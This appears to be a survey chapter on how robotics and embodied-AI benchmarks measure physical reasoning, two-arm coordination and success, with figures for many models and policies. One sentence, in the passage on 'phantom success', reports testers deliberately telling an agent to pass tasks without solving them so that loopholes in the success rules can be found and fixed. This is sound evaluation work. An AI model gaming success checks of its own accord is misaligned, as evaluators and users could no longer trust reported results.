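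Maurya and colleagues score language models in three stages. First, the model describes what makes the task difficult, and a person marks the description against a list of points for that task. Then it proposes a plan, and a person judges whether the plan would work. Finally, it controls the robot by choosing from ready-made movements, and it receives new images and force readings after each one.

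GPT-5.5 scored 74% on understanding, 70% on planning and 11% on execution. When it was given exact object positions, its execution score rose to 19%. The understanding and planning scores cover all 35 tasks, but the execution scores cover only 16, because a full run of the execution stage cost about $1,800. The choice of tasks can't fully explain the drop. GPT-5.5 failed every attempt on 13 of the 16 tasks. It always succeeded at toppling a single line of dominoes, where a rough push is good enough, and never succeeded where it needed precise alignment or timing.

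The first two scores are probably somewhat generous, because a person can accept a plan such as "slide the plate to the edge, then grasp it" even if the model has not specified how far to slide the plate, and choosing that distance is part of the physical reasoning. The wording of the task also matters. The models did better on a hard balancing task than on an easier one, and Maurya and colleagues note that the instructions for the harder task explicitly encouraged reasoning about the centre of mass.

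The models' planning fell furthest behind their understanding when the order or timing of actions mattered. When the robot had to catch a sliding object, the models scored 88% to 95% for understanding, but most of their plans failed completely because they left out tracking the object or timing the catch.

Maurya and colleagues also trained policies on 200 demonstrations per task. The best averaged 24% success, and two pretrained VLAs managed 1% or less before this training. The researchers then changed the physical property central to certain tasks. One trained VLA balanced a rod 71% of the time, but only 12% after they shifted the rod's centre of mass. The policy had apparently learned where to place that particular rod and could not adjust to a different balance point. Success on the dominoes fell much less, from 73% to 52%, probably because an imprecise push still works.

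### Learning a fact by experiment

Some physical properties can't be seen. A beam's stiffness, for example, shows only when something bends the beam. *EmbodiedLab* consists of 35 experiments of this kind, from measuring a lens's focal length to titrating an acid. The agent gets a goal but no method, so it has to choose the instruments, operate them with a robot arm, read the dials through cameras and decide when it has enough readings. It can submit only one result, which must cite readings it took.

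Every run has new hidden values, so an agent cannot rely on a remembered answer. Guessing the best fixed answer without any experiment would be correct in 4% of cases on average. In the five tasks where the agent must build the best possible device, such as a bridge that carries a heavy load, the textbook design meets the required standard in 6% of cases.

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 41% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra in 36% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 26%. To find the cause of the failures, the researchers took parts of the job away from three agents in five of the experiments:

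| What the agent still had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Operate and read the instruments, with the method supplied | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the method and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Only read the instruments and calculate | 80% | 70% | 40% |

Judging by the percentages, each cell covers about ten runs, so small differences mean little, but the jump from 20% to 90% is large enough to trust. GPT-6 Astra could design these experiments well once it no longer had to handle the apparatus. The textbook experiments are a weak test of design, since a model has probably read about Hooke's law many times. The changing values stop it from recalling the answer, but it can still recall the method.

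Giving the agents the method even seems to have hurt their performance slightly. They followed the written steps without adapting them to what was happening on the bench. For instance, they read a pointer before the tray had come to rest.

The device-building tasks are a better test of exploration, because hidden properties make the textbook design fall short and the agent has to compare alternatives. Across all seven models, agents measured at most one design in 80% of runs, and 51% of the failed runs that the agent ended had more than a third of the budget left. This resembles the greedy behaviour in *BuilderBench*, though the models are much newer. Lack of curiosity only partly explains it, since in 66% of runs the agent never got as far as measuring a design of its own, often because it could not fit the parts together.

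### Ruling out other explanations

Success in any of these tests is evidence of physical reasoning only if the agent could not easily have succeeded another way. The simplest alternative to check is a ready-made planner, which the tester can run on every task, as Huang and colleagues did, to see which ones it solves. Success on the tight shelf then shows at most that a language model can choose skills as well as a search program. The hook task is more informative because the available skills do not solve it. Similarly, the 90% on easy block structures in *BuilderBench* is mostly evidence that the models can turn a list of coordinates into pick-and-place commands.

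Trial and error is harder to rule out, because testers sometimes want to measure how well an agent learns from its attempts. With unlimited resets, a coding agent could solve the T-block task by turning the base in steps of 5° and trying each angle. It would have to try at most 18 angles, since a square looks the same after a 90° turn, and it would need no understanding of balance beyond the idea of turning the base. Testers should therefore report how many attempts the agent used and how many a random player needs. A stronger control is to allow only one submission and change the hidden values after every attempt, so that a lucky answer from the previous attempt is useless.

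The most awkward problem in testing language models is that they may recall a solution instead of working it out. The simple overhanging stack is a standard example in mathematics teaching, and Ghugare and colleagues have published an illustrated solution to the T-block. They expect models to memorise such solutions eventually and plan to respond with new structures. *ExplorationBench* (2026), which does not use physical simulation, instead has hidden rules that conflict with what a model already knows. Recall therefore leads to wrong answers, and the agent has to experiment before it faces unseen tasks.

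A physical version has to change something that the solution depends on. Weaker gravity would not work, because the overhang limits above do not depend on gravity's strength. Unevenly weighted cubes would work better. Suppose each upper cube in the T-block task is heavier on one side, so that its centre of mass is a quarter of a width off centre. If the heavy side faces outward, the centre of mass is 0.75 from the middle of the base, beyond the 0.707 that a turned base can reach, and the cube falls. It also falls if the heavy side faces sideways. An agent that remembered to turn the base but ignored the upper cubes' uneven weight would succeed about one time in 16. An agent that tipped each cube to find its heavy side could turn both heavy sides inward, and the T would then stand even on an unturned base.

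## Testing the coordination of two arms

A second arm would make some of the building problems above much easier. In the leaning tower, for example, one arm could hold an overhanging cube while the other fetched a counterweight, so the agent wouldn't need a scaffold. But the agent would also have to choose which arm does what, keep the arms from colliding, and make sure that one hand doesn't let go before the other has a grip.

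*Bimanual coordination* is the control of two arms whose motions or forces depend on each other. A robot that sorts screws with one hand while wiping the table with the other is not coordinating its arms. A tester therefore needs to know how the arms depend on each other in a given task, and whether the agent could have succeeded without coordinating them.

### Four ways to divide the work

Several recent tests draw on a taxonomy that Franziska Krebs and Tamim Asfour published in 2022. According to *A Taxonomy of Self-Handover* (2025), it classifies actions by whether the arms coordinate at all, how the hands depend on each other in space and time, and whether their motions are symmetric. Jülg, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *DuoBench*, adapted it into four categories based on the role each arm plays. The two schemes match roughly as follows:

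| How the arms depend on each other | Krebs and Asfour | *DuoBench* | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They don't | Uncoordinated | Parallel execution | Each arm sorts its own objects |
| Through timing | Loosely coupled | Sequential handoff | One arm passes a cube to the other |
| One holds while the other works | Tightly coupled, asymmetric | Asymmetric support | One arm holds a lid open while the other puts a cube in the box |
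| Both grip one object | Tightly coupled, symmetric | Bimanual manipulation | Both arms lift a pot |

A single activity can involve several categories of coordination. *Bringing motion taxonomies to continuous domains via GPLVM on hyperbolic manifolds* (2022) used recordings of a person doing kitchen work. Rolling dough was symmetric and tightly coupled, but peeling a cucumber included one-handed, loosely coupled and tightly coupled movements. A label for a whole task therefore describes only its most demanding part.

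Researchers also define the categories differently. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) counts one arm holding a container while the other picks up an object as independent work. If the object has to go into the container, most people would call that coordination. *Bi-KVIL* (2024), a method for learning from demonstrations, makes some of the categories measurable. It classes a movement as symmetric and tightly coupled if, for a noticeable time, both hands grasp the same object and the distance between them hardly changes. A program can check this in a recording without information about the purpose of the task.

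### Two grippers on one rigid object

When two grippers hold the same rigid object, the arms, the object and the robot's body form a closed loop. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of one gripper, so two grippers need twelve, while the object needs only six. Once both grippers hold the object firmly, six of the twelve determine how it moves, and errors in the other six can only squeeze, stretch, bend or twist it.

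Suppose each arm's controller behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, which pulls the gripper towards its target with a force proportional to the remaining distance. The arms hold a rigid bar of length *L*, and their targets are slightly too close together, at a distance of *L* − δ. Let the left target be at 0 and the right target at *L* − δ. If the left gripper is at *x*, the right one must be at *x* + *L*, and the forces on the bar are

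left: −*kx*,  right: −*k*(*x* + δ)

The bar comes to rest when the two forces add up to zero, which happens at *x* = −δ/2. Each gripper then pushes inwards with

*F* = *k*δ/2

If each arm has a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and their targets disagree by 5 mm, each arm pushes or pulls on the bar with a force of 5 N. A small timing error can cause the same disagreement. For example, if the arms carry the bar lengthwise at 10 cm per second and one lags by 0.05 seconds, their targets differ by 5 mm.

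If the targets are too far apart instead, the arms pull on the bar with the same 5 N, and friction must resist the pull. With two fingers and a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 5 N to keep hold of the bar, about five times the force needed to hold the 0.1 kg cube from the earlier example. Controllers with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m would raise the pull to 50 N. A common remedy is to make one arm softer. For arms with stiffnesses *k*₁ and *k*₂, the pull is δ*k*₁*k*₂/(*k*₁ + *k*₂), so lowering one arm's stiffness from 2,000 to 200 N/m reduces it from 5 N to about 0.9 N.

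The two arms' squeezing forces cancel, so the squeeze does not move the object and is hard to see in a camera image. A success check based only on positions will accept a pot that arrives in the right place, whether the arms squeezed it with 1 N or 50 N. On real arms, the larger force could crush a cardboard box or trigger a safety stop. The tester can measure the squeeze as half the difference between the two hands' forces on the object, along the line that joins the hands. None of the three benchmarks below that test trained policies with grippers, *BiCoord*, *DuoBench* and *RoboEval*, measures it. A limit on contact force, like the one that caused some of GPT-6 Astra's failures on wooden locks, would also catch excessive squeezing.

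The simulator may even hide a disagreement between the arms, because softened friction lets a gripped object creep, as the pen did between two fingers. With a tolerance speed of 1 cm per second, each grip could slide by several millimetres within a second, which would remove most of a 5 mm disagreement. A real grip would either hold and put the full force on the object, or slip suddenly.

### When one arm would have been enough

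A two-armed robot can complete many tasks without coordinating its arms. It can put a cube in a bowl with one arm while the other stays still, or clear a table by using its arms in turn. *Rethinking Bimanual Robotic Manipulation* (2025) used seven tasks from the two-armed suite RoboTwin and classed five of them as uncoordinated. In those five, the arms need to take account of each other only to avoid colliding.

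*DualTHOR* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tests simulated humanoid robots on 356 household tasks, including some that need both arms, some that one arm could do more slowly, and some ordinary one-armed tasks. On one of the two robots, GPT-4o succeeded in 52% of the one-armed tasks, 40% of the tasks where the second arm was optional, and 24% of those that need both arms. These figures come from runs in which every action worked, so the failures were in planning.

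The drop is weaker evidence about coordination than it looks, because most of the two-armed tasks are several one-armed tasks joined together. At 52% each, GPT-4o would complete two one-armed tasks in a row 27% of the time, which is close to its two-armed score of 24%. Li and colleagues do describe one failure specific to two arms. A model sometimes plans to fill the left hand early, when the next object is on the left and out of the right hand's reach.

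A better comparison is to park one arm out of the way, tell the agent, and run the same task with the same time limit. If the success rate hardly changes, the task does not need two arms. A trained policy should be compared with a version trained with one arm, since a policy that has only seen two moving arms may fail simply because the images look unfamiliar. Where one arm's job is to hold something, the tester can replace it with a fixed clamp. If the other arm does no worse, the holding arm did nothing that a clamp could not do. This is a simple control, but none of the benchmarks in this section seems to include it among its main experiments.

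A time limit can also rule out taking turns. Two jobs that take eight seconds each can be done one after the other within 20 seconds, but not within 10. Measuring how much of the time both arms are moving is more direct. Simultaneous movement still doesn't prove that the arms depend on each other, since the screw-sorting robot would score highly without any such dependence. Disturbing one arm helps to test for it. If the tester delays the giving arm by half a second during a handover, a coordinated receiving arm waits, whereas one replaying a memorised motion closes its gripper before the object arrives.

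The success predicate can also require contact from both hands. For a pot, the left gripper could have to stay on the left handle and the right gripper on the right handle while the pot is in the air. A robot could still pass by lifting with one arm and resting the other gripper on its handle, so the rule should also require each hand to carry a minimum share of the weight, such as a quarter.

### How closely do the arms work together?

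RLBench2 and RoboTwin made two-armed simulation tests common. RLBench2 has 13 tasks for two Franka arms that face each other across a table, and RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argued in *BiCoord* that the tasks in both suites are short and need little coordination, and they devised measures to show this.

They count an arm as active at a time step if it is moving or its gripper is closed. Let *mₜ* be 1 when both arms are active at step *t* and 0 otherwise, and let *rₜ* be the distance between the hands divided by their distance at the start. For any threshold *d*, SMP(*d*) is the share of steps at which both arms are active and *rₜ* is below *d*. Their measure of coupling, the Spatial-Temporal Integral, averages this share over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

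STI = ∫₀¹ SMP(*d*) d*d*

The integral simplifies, because a step with both arms active counts for every threshold above *rₜ*. For an episode of *T* steps,

STI = (1/*T*) Σₜ *mₜ* · max(0, 1 − *rₜ*)

A step therefore contributes more when both arms are active and the hands are close together. If the hands start 60 cm apart, a handover with the hands 6 cm apart contributes 0.9 per step. These are the averages over the suites' demonstrations:

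| Suite | Both arms active | Average hand distance, relative to the start | STI | Stages per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLBench2 | 97% | 115% | 11% | 1.6 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 26% | 82% | 8% | 1.6 |
| *BiCoord* | 93% | 56% | 42% | 4.3 |

In RLBench2 both arms are nearly always active but far apart, while in RoboTwin they are closer together but mostly take turns.

Jülg and colleagues describe RLBench2 differently, as a suite in which most tasks test *only* tightly coupled motion. Both descriptions can be right, because STI measures closeness, not forces. Two arms carrying a wide tray have an STI of zero if their hands stay as far apart as they were at the start, even though the arms form the closed loop described above. Two arms stacking separate piles side by side can have a high STI even though they depend on each other only to avoid a collision.

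The table also describes how the demonstrations were done, which may not be the only way to do the task. RoboTwin's 26% shows that its demonstrators mostly used one arm at a time, but using both at once might be faster. Testers would learn more about an agent by computing the measure from the agent's own successful episodes and comparing it with the demonstrations.

Peng, Gao and colleagues then built 18 longer tasks on RoboTwin's software, such as cooking with a skillet while the other arm adds bread, and trained four policies on 100 demonstrations per task. The best, a VLA called π0, succeeded in 46% of attempts with a separate copy trained for each task, and in 27% with one copy trained on all of them. All four policies swapped the positions of two pots in at least 81% of attempts, but none succeeded in more than 2% at tipping a block from one bowl into another, usually because they started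 to tip before the bowls lined up.

The bowl task is a reasonable test of coordination, since one bowl has to be in place before the other tips. But a faulty contact constant in RoboTwin lowered success on tasks with containers, and the *BiCoord* tasks may have inherited this error. In other tasks, the weakness had little to do with the second arm. For example, when dividing a tower of coloured blocks, π0 moved blocks to the wrong side after their colours and order changed.

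### Where two-armed policies fail

*DuoBench* has eleven tasks in its four categories, all in MuJoCo, for a pair of Franka arms with two-fingered grippers. Each task has between three and six stages, and Jülg and colleagues define an episode's stage at the next time step as

stageₜ₊₁ = max(stageₜ, the highest *k* whose conditions all hold at step *t*)

The progress score is the average final stage divided by the number of stages. The stage never goes down, so a policy that lifts a pot and then drops it still gets credit for lifting it.

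They trained three policies on 50 human demonstrations per task and gave each 100 attempts per task. ACT, a small policy trained separately for each task, succeeded 13% of the time on average. The two larger VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, each managed 7%. The category averages are odd at first sight:

| Category | Tasks | ACT | π0.5 | X-VLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel execution | 1 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
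| Sequential handoff | 3 | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| Asymmetric support | 3 | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| Bimanual manipulation | 4 | 17% | 8% | 10% |

The success rate is lowest in the parallel category, where the arms don't have to coordinate. That category has only one task, sorting objects into bins, and Jülg and colleagues suggest that the policies struggled with demonstrations that sorted the objects in different orders. The category averages therefore mostly reflect how hard the individual tasks are.

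The stages show that many episodes ended before any coordination was necessary, often because an arm failed to grasp its object. In a task where one arm has to hold open the lid of a chest, all three policies had a progress score of 0.00. They essentially never reached the first stage, so the test can't show whether they would have held the lid long enough for the other arm. In another task, two arms have to hold a maze and tilt it so that a ball rolls to the goal. The policies had an average progress score of about 0.7 over the four stages but succeeded in only 1% to 12% of attempts, so they usually got through most of the task and failed at the end.

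Jülg and colleagues repeated four tasks, one from each category, on real arms, with objects that other laboratories can 3D-print. Each policy had 15 attempts per task, and a person judged the stages. Grasping was again the main obstacle. In the cube transfer, the handover often worked once the first arm had a secure grip. In the maze task, policies sometimes gripped the maze correctly with both hands but then didn't tilt it in a useful direction. The handover was probably not the weakest part for these policies, and a tester who wants to measure it should report success among the episodes that reach it.

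Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, looked for signs of poor coordination in the motion itself. Their eight tasks, with three to five variations each, include lifting a tray, packing a box and handing over a rod. Two of their measures compare the hands at each step:

Δ*z* = average of |*z*_left − *z*_right|  and  Δ*v* = average of ‖*v*_left − *v*_right‖

Here *z* is a hand's height and *v* its velocity. Lower values count as better coordination. This makes sense for carrying a tray. If the hands are 40 cm apart, a height difference of 3.5 cm tilts the tray by 5°, which may be enough for a glass to slide. It makes less sense for a handover, in which one hand has to wait and the hands then move apart, or for stacking, in which one hand may hold the lower block. Two arms that never move would also get the best possible Δ*v*, zero.

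The results partly support this. Across all their measures of motion, which also include smoothness, collisions and slips, 59.4% of the combinations of task and measure had a statistically significant correlation with success, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But the strength of the correlations varied by task, and for some measures the correlation changed sign, so a low Δ*v* is not a general sign of coordination.

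The measures were more useful for comparing policies with similar success rates. When the tray started at varying angles, four policies lifted it in 63% to 76% of attempts, with no statistically significant differences, but ACT let it slip less often than the others. In another version, the tray started where the two arms could not both reach it, so one arm had to drag it closer first. ACT's success rate fell to 32%, and none of the others exceeded 2%. This version tests whether a policy can switch from using one arm alone to lifting with both.

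### Which arm should reach?

Language models that control two arms have to decide which arm to use. *ST-BiBench* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), first released as BiManiBench, tested more than 30 models on this choice, on planning and on direct control. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

In the planning part, a model chooses from seven ready-made actions, such as grasping and placing, to complete 14 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 70% of attempts and GPT-5 in 67%. GPT-5 did better when the arms had separate jobs (77%) than when one arm's work had to come before the other's (60%), and most of the other strong models had a similar gap.

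While running these tasks, Wu and colleagues noticed what they call the *proximity paradox*. A model would work out a sensible order of steps and then assign an object on the far left to the right arm. The arm would have to stretch across the table, where it may collide with the other arm or lose precise control near the limit of its reach. To measure this separately, they showed the models a scene and asked which arm should grasp the target. The nearer arm scores 100. The other arm scores

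100 · exp(−*d*²/2σ²)

where *d* is the object's distance from the centre line and σ sets how quickly the score falls. An object near the middle therefore costs little whichever arm the model picks. The strongest models scored about 95, and the weakest, Llama 3.2 11B, scored 54, close to the minimum of 50 that a random choice would earn on average.

A score of 95 means that the model picked the wrong arm at least 5% of the time. If a task has four objects and the errors are independent, the model would pick the wrong arm at least once in about 19% of attempts. But in Wu and colleagues' analysis, choosing the wrong arm accounted for only 12% of GPT-5's errors and 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 more often misjudged the state of the task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often put actions in the wrong order or brought the two arms into conflict.

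The rule that the nearer arm is always correct also leaves out whether an arm is already in use. If the left hand is holding a lid, the right arm may be the only sensible choice for an object on the left. The test measures whether a model knows what each arm can reach, which it needs for coordination, but choosing between two free arms is easier than coordinating them.

In the third part, models are given exact object positions and directly set the position, orientation and grip of both hands. GPT-5 succeeded in 67% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 25%. Only this part includes tasks that require both arms to act simultaneously. In all parts, Wu and colleagues judge success by the final state and accept both parallel and sequential solutions. This is fair to a model that finds an unexpected solution, but it also means a model can score highly on planning while using only one arm at a time.

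### Two knobs at once

*HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating coordination from what each arm can do alone. The benchmark, from Tsinghua University and partner institutions, has 66 tasks for robots with jointed fingers, 50 of them with human demonstrations. The researchers trained eight policies on all 50 and gave each policy 100 attempts per task. The best policy succeeded 29.1% of the time.

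In one task, the robot has to set two knobs to given angles. Both knobs must be within 5° of their targets at the same moment, nearly still and in the robot's grasp, before the hands let go. Over the 800 attempts by the eight policies, the results were:

| Event | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Left knob reached its target at some point | 411 |
| Right knob reached its target at some point | 416 |
| Both reached their targets at some point | 219 |
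| Both were on target at the same time | 38 |
| Success | 5 |

Each hand turned its own knob to the target in about half of the 800 attempts. If the hands were completely independent, both knobs would reach their targets in about 214 attempts (800 × 0.514 × 0.52), close to the observed 219. In only 38 of those 219 were both knobs on target at the same time. When the first knob reached its target, the other was typically still 64° away. The first hand then kept turning, and in most cases its knob was off target again after about a third of a second.

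Part of this failure is probably due to a weakness at holding still rather than poor coordination. In another task, the robot opens a laptop to a given angle. Two of the policies reached the angle in 73 and 71 of 100 attempts, but the screen was still at that angle at the end in only 23 and 67. A policy that pushes a screen past its target would presumably do the same with a knob. A version of the task with one knob would show how much of the loss comes from needing both.

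The policies could act with both hands at once. In a pouring task, the two streams of seasoning overlapped in 306 of the 398 attempts in which both hands hit their targets. The policies had more trouble passing a block from one hand to the other. Both hands held the block at some point in 367 attempts, but the receiving hand took over successfully in only 188. In 175 of the other 179, the block fell, typically 0.3 seconds after the giving hand let go. Because Luo and colleagues count only attempts in which both hands already held the block, these figures are much better evidence about handovers than an overall success rate. The giving hand may have released too early, or the receiving hand's grip may have been too weak. Force readings from the receiving fingers just before the release would help to tell these apart.

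GPT-6 Astra, which had no training on the benchmark, succeeded in 26 of 500 attempts (5.2%) at the same 50 tasks. It had no ready-made grasp and had to specify the pose of each palm and up to 40 finger joints, although the simulation paused while it computed its next action. Nearly 40% of its attempts ended because it reached its call limit. The model would have to control one hand before it could coordinate two, so its low score here gives little information about its two-handed coordination.

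## Scoring an attempt and locating the failure

An agent's apparent control of its hands also depends on how the tester defines success. In the laptop task from *HandsOn*, two of the policies would score almost the same under a rule that accepts the right angle at any moment, but one scores almost three times as high as the other under a rule that checks the end of the episode. Neither score shows what went wrong in the failed attempts.

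### What a success rule checks

The success predicate for the cube and the bowl can be just In(cube, bowl). Longer tasks usually need four kinds of condition, and the Rubik's cube tasks in *Embodied Playground* use all of them. The cube must have uniform faces, the robot must follow the fixture's rules throughout, the robot must return the cube to its home position and let go, and the cube must then stay still for half a second.

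Let *G*(*t*) mean that the goal state holds at time *t*, *R*(*t*) that the robot has let go, and *V*(*t*) that the robot is breaking a rule. With a stability window of length *w*, an attempt succeeds if there is a time *t* within the limit such that

*G*(*s*) and *R*(*s*) hold for every *s* from *t* − *w* to *t*, and *V*(*s*) holds for no *s* from 0 to *t*.

Adding a condition can lower the score but never raise it. Two of GPT-6 Astra's failures in *Embodied First Exam* illustrate the effect. In one, a robot hand had to fit the front guard onto a fan. It seated the guard twice, but both times the guard came off as the fingers withdrew. A rule that required neither release nor a stability window would have counted the guard as seated. In the other, the robot had to tip a tray so that a potato rolled into a box without being touched. The potato reached the box, but a finger had brushed it earlier,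 so the attempt failed. Whether that contact should matter depends on what the tester wants to measure.

The score also depends on the window, the length of time for which success must last. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands. In one, the hand must hold an object above the table for 20 seconds, and in another, for half a second. Suppose a hand is equally likely to lose its grip at any moment and does so after 10 seconds on average. The share of its lifts that last *w* seconds is then e^(−*w*/10), or 95% for the short window and 14% for the long one. Of the 113 papers, 98 state a success criterion, and no two state the same one. In one of these papers, the policy signals when it has reached the goal, and the researchers measure the error at that moment.

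A rule can also leave out part of the instruction, so that an incomplete attempt passes. Song and colleagues call this a *phantom success*. In their example, the rule passes a robot that only lifts a bottle 3 cm off the table, although the instruction included shaking it. A recorded demonstration will not reveal this mistake, because it shows only that the rule accepts a correct attempt.

Wang and colleagues therefore also check that every task fails when the robot does nothing. Before adding a group of tasks, they tell an agent to pass the tests without solving the tasks, and they fix the rule if it succeeds. This is a good way to find loopholes, but it does not find rules that reject valid solutions their designers never thought of.

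### Partial credit and averages

Partial credit distinguishes an attempt that failed at the last step from one that never started. *DuoBench*, for example, credits the highest stage a policy has reached, even if the policy later undoes it. The alternative is to count the stages that hold at a given moment, so the score can fall during an attempt.

Either method can give a robot credit for something it did not do. In one household task, a robot has to bring a tomato and a carton of milk from a car to the fridge, then close the car and the fridge. The task has six stages, and one of them, having the fridge closed, is already satisfied at the start. A robot that never moves would therefore score one sixth, and a robot that opens the fridge, as it must, would temporarily lose that credit. A fairer score would count only changes that the robot has to bring about.

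An attempt can also earn high partial credit and still fail. In two safety-related suites of *Embodied First Exam*, 13% and 18% of failed attempts met every stage at the same moment, so they would receive a perfect progress score. Most of these attempts in the larger suite broke a rule.

The score also depends on how a paper combines results from the same attempts, so a reader needs to know which method it used. In *Embodied Playground*, GPT-6 Astra solved 23% of the 400 combinations of task and starting condition within two tries, or 20% if each of the five suites counts equally. Of the 100 tasks, it solved 40 under at least one starting condition and nine under all four.

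### Rules that the agent did not know

A failure can be hard to interpret if the agent did not know the rule it broke, even when the rule is sensible. Chen and colleagues audited GPT-6 Astra's 645 scored failures and found that 574 (89%) involved a rule or threshold the task had not fully disclosed. Examples include the margin on the launcher's joint speeds, the amount of contact that ends an attempt on a wooden lock, and how far a fixed joint in the cube tasks may give way. The researchers left the scores unchanged and reported the problem separately.

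The audit does not show that missing information caused all 574 failures. An agent that crushes a lock piece has a problem with force whether or not it knows the exact limit. Not knowing that a requirement exists is also a bigger handicap than not knowing a tolerance, and the 574 failures include both cases. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 91 of its 736 scored attempts, or 12%. If full disclosure had turned every affected failure into a success, its success rate would have been 90%. Neither figure is a believable estimate of how it would have done with full disclosure, and the audit alone is not enough to determine where between them the rate would fall.

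Claude Opus 5.5 solved 133 of the 400 combinations and GPT-6 Astra solved 91, presumably with the same gaps in their instructions. So the gaps did not make the tasks impossible in general. They may still have hurt one model more than the other, and Chen and colleagues audited only GPT-6 Astra.

The recorded reasons for failure mostly concern physical limits, which is a further problem for the claim that the failures show weak *reasoning*. The 211 failed attempts with the ball launcher included 86 violations of its elevation limit and 50 launches before the robot had finished an aiming cycle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the most common problems were overlapping bodies and displaced rings. An agent with the right plan can still fail in these ways. Chen and colleagues add that these records do not establish whether the agent, the controller or the simulator was responsible.

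The scores therefore measure how often GPT-6 Astra completed the tasks under the rules as programmed, but they are poor evidence about why it failed. Chen and colleagues say that separating the causes will take tests with fully disclosed rules and controlled comparisons that vary the agent's access, controller and feedback. The simplest such test would rerun the same 100 tasks, changing only the instructions to include the missing thresholds. If GPT-6 Astra still failed about as often, the gaps in disclosure would be a minor flaw.

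Task designers can avoid the problem by stating each success condition in the instruction, with the same threshold that the program uses, as Wang and colleagues do. Lai and colleagues recommend an "ambiguity check" of whether people would read the task and its success conditions consistently. They also note that many defects become visible only once agents attempt the tasks, so a check before release is not enough.

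### Finding the stage where an attempt failed

Wang and colleagues used coding agents to find where attempts failed. For 427 of the 456 core tasks in their exam, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a *task graph*, which lists the stages of the task and any required order among them. The graphs have 5.6 stages on average. In the grocery task, for example, the fridge must be open before the food can go in, but the robot can close the car at any point.

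The coding agents then studied the replay video and logs of each attempt and assigned each failed attempt at most one failure stage. If something irreversible happened, such as a fall, they generally chose the stage where it happened. Otherwise they chose the stage with the earliest uncorrected mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 put the tomato in the fridge and then fell while carrying the milk, so its failure stage is putting in the milk.

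If different agents fail at the same stage, the difficulty probably lies in that step of the task and not in one agent's habits. To measure this, suppose that *n* agents failed a test, *nₖ* of them at stage *k*. The share of pairs of agents that failed at the same stage is

*D* = Σₖ *nₖ*(*nₖ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

If two agents fail at the second stage and one at the fourth, one of the three pairs agrees, so *D* is 1/3. For the top three (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), *D* averages 56% over 217 sensor-only tests (95% interval 50% to 62%). Chance would give 31%, even after accounting for the tendency to fail early in a task.

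Agents that fail at the same stage often fail for different reasons. Across all eight agents, only 40% of pairs that failed at the same stage showed the same visible problem, such as a dropped object or a loss of balance. In one test, a robot had to catch a ball in a cup, pour it into a slot and catch it again on the rebound. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch and missed the second. Four of them hit the slot or the ramp with the cup, one held the cup too high, and two never got the ball out of the cup. Three agents made the second catch when they had privileged access, so it was possible.

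How often agents fail also depends on the kind of stage. Wang and colleagues class a stage as *precise* if it needs a tight fit, an exact pose or path, or contact with a moving object, and as *coarse* if it needs only a grasp, a region, a container, or an open or closed door. Among agents that reached a stage, moving from privileged to sensor-only access raised the failure rate from 22% to 56% at precise stages and from 22% to 38% at coarse ones. The rate rose from 34% to 80% for assembling parts and from 1% to 2% for pressing a button.

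These averages compare different attempts, because an agent with privileged access may reach stages that it never reaches with sensors alone. When Wang and colleagues compared only cases where the same agent reached the same stage under both kinds of access, the increase was 25 points at precise stages and 15 at coarse ones. The difference between the two increases is smaller than in the averages but still clear, with a 95% interval of 5 to 16 points.

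### Does exact information help at precise stages?

Exact object positions should help most where precision matters. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the tests that GPT-6 Astra failed using only its sensors and counted how many it passed in the controlled runs that gave it more help. They also used the run that changed nothing except hiding the success signal as a rough measure of how often a second try succeeds without extra help.

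| Run | Failures at precise stages that it solved (of 91) | Failures at coarse stages that it solved (of 97) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success signal hidden, no help | 19% | 14% |
| Exact state of every object | 21% | 34% |
| Unlimited resets and saved states | 36% | 44% |
| Both kinds of help | 47% | 67% |
| Full privileged access | 73% | 60% |

At precise stages, exact state alone did about as well as trying again. Resets solved 33 of the 91 failures, and 31 of these successes came after a reset or a restored state. At coarse stages, exact state alone helped a good deal.

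A likely explanation is that the agent can know where a hole is without knowing how the peg will behave when it touches the rim. It can learn that by trying, and a reset undoes any damage so it can try again. But the state query also left out goal markers and target zones, which could matter more for hitting an exact target than for putting food in a fridge. Exact state did help at precise stages when added to resets, raising the share solved from 36% to 47%, so the agent may need to be able to retry before better information helps. All these runs used a single agent, so the pattern may not hold for others.

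### How far to trust labels written by models

Coding agents wrote all the labels behind the stage findings. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the rest and reviewed every file. People checked earlier versions by hand and turned the errors they found into worked examples for the prompts. The agents then wrote all the labels again, so the earlier checks do not give an error rate for the final ones.

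Random mistakes about the failure stage would mostly make agents look less alike, so they cannot easily explain why 56% of pairs agree. A systematic tendency to blame a particular conspicuous step, however, would make agents look more alike. GPT-6.1 Sol also belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge could bias comparisons between agents.

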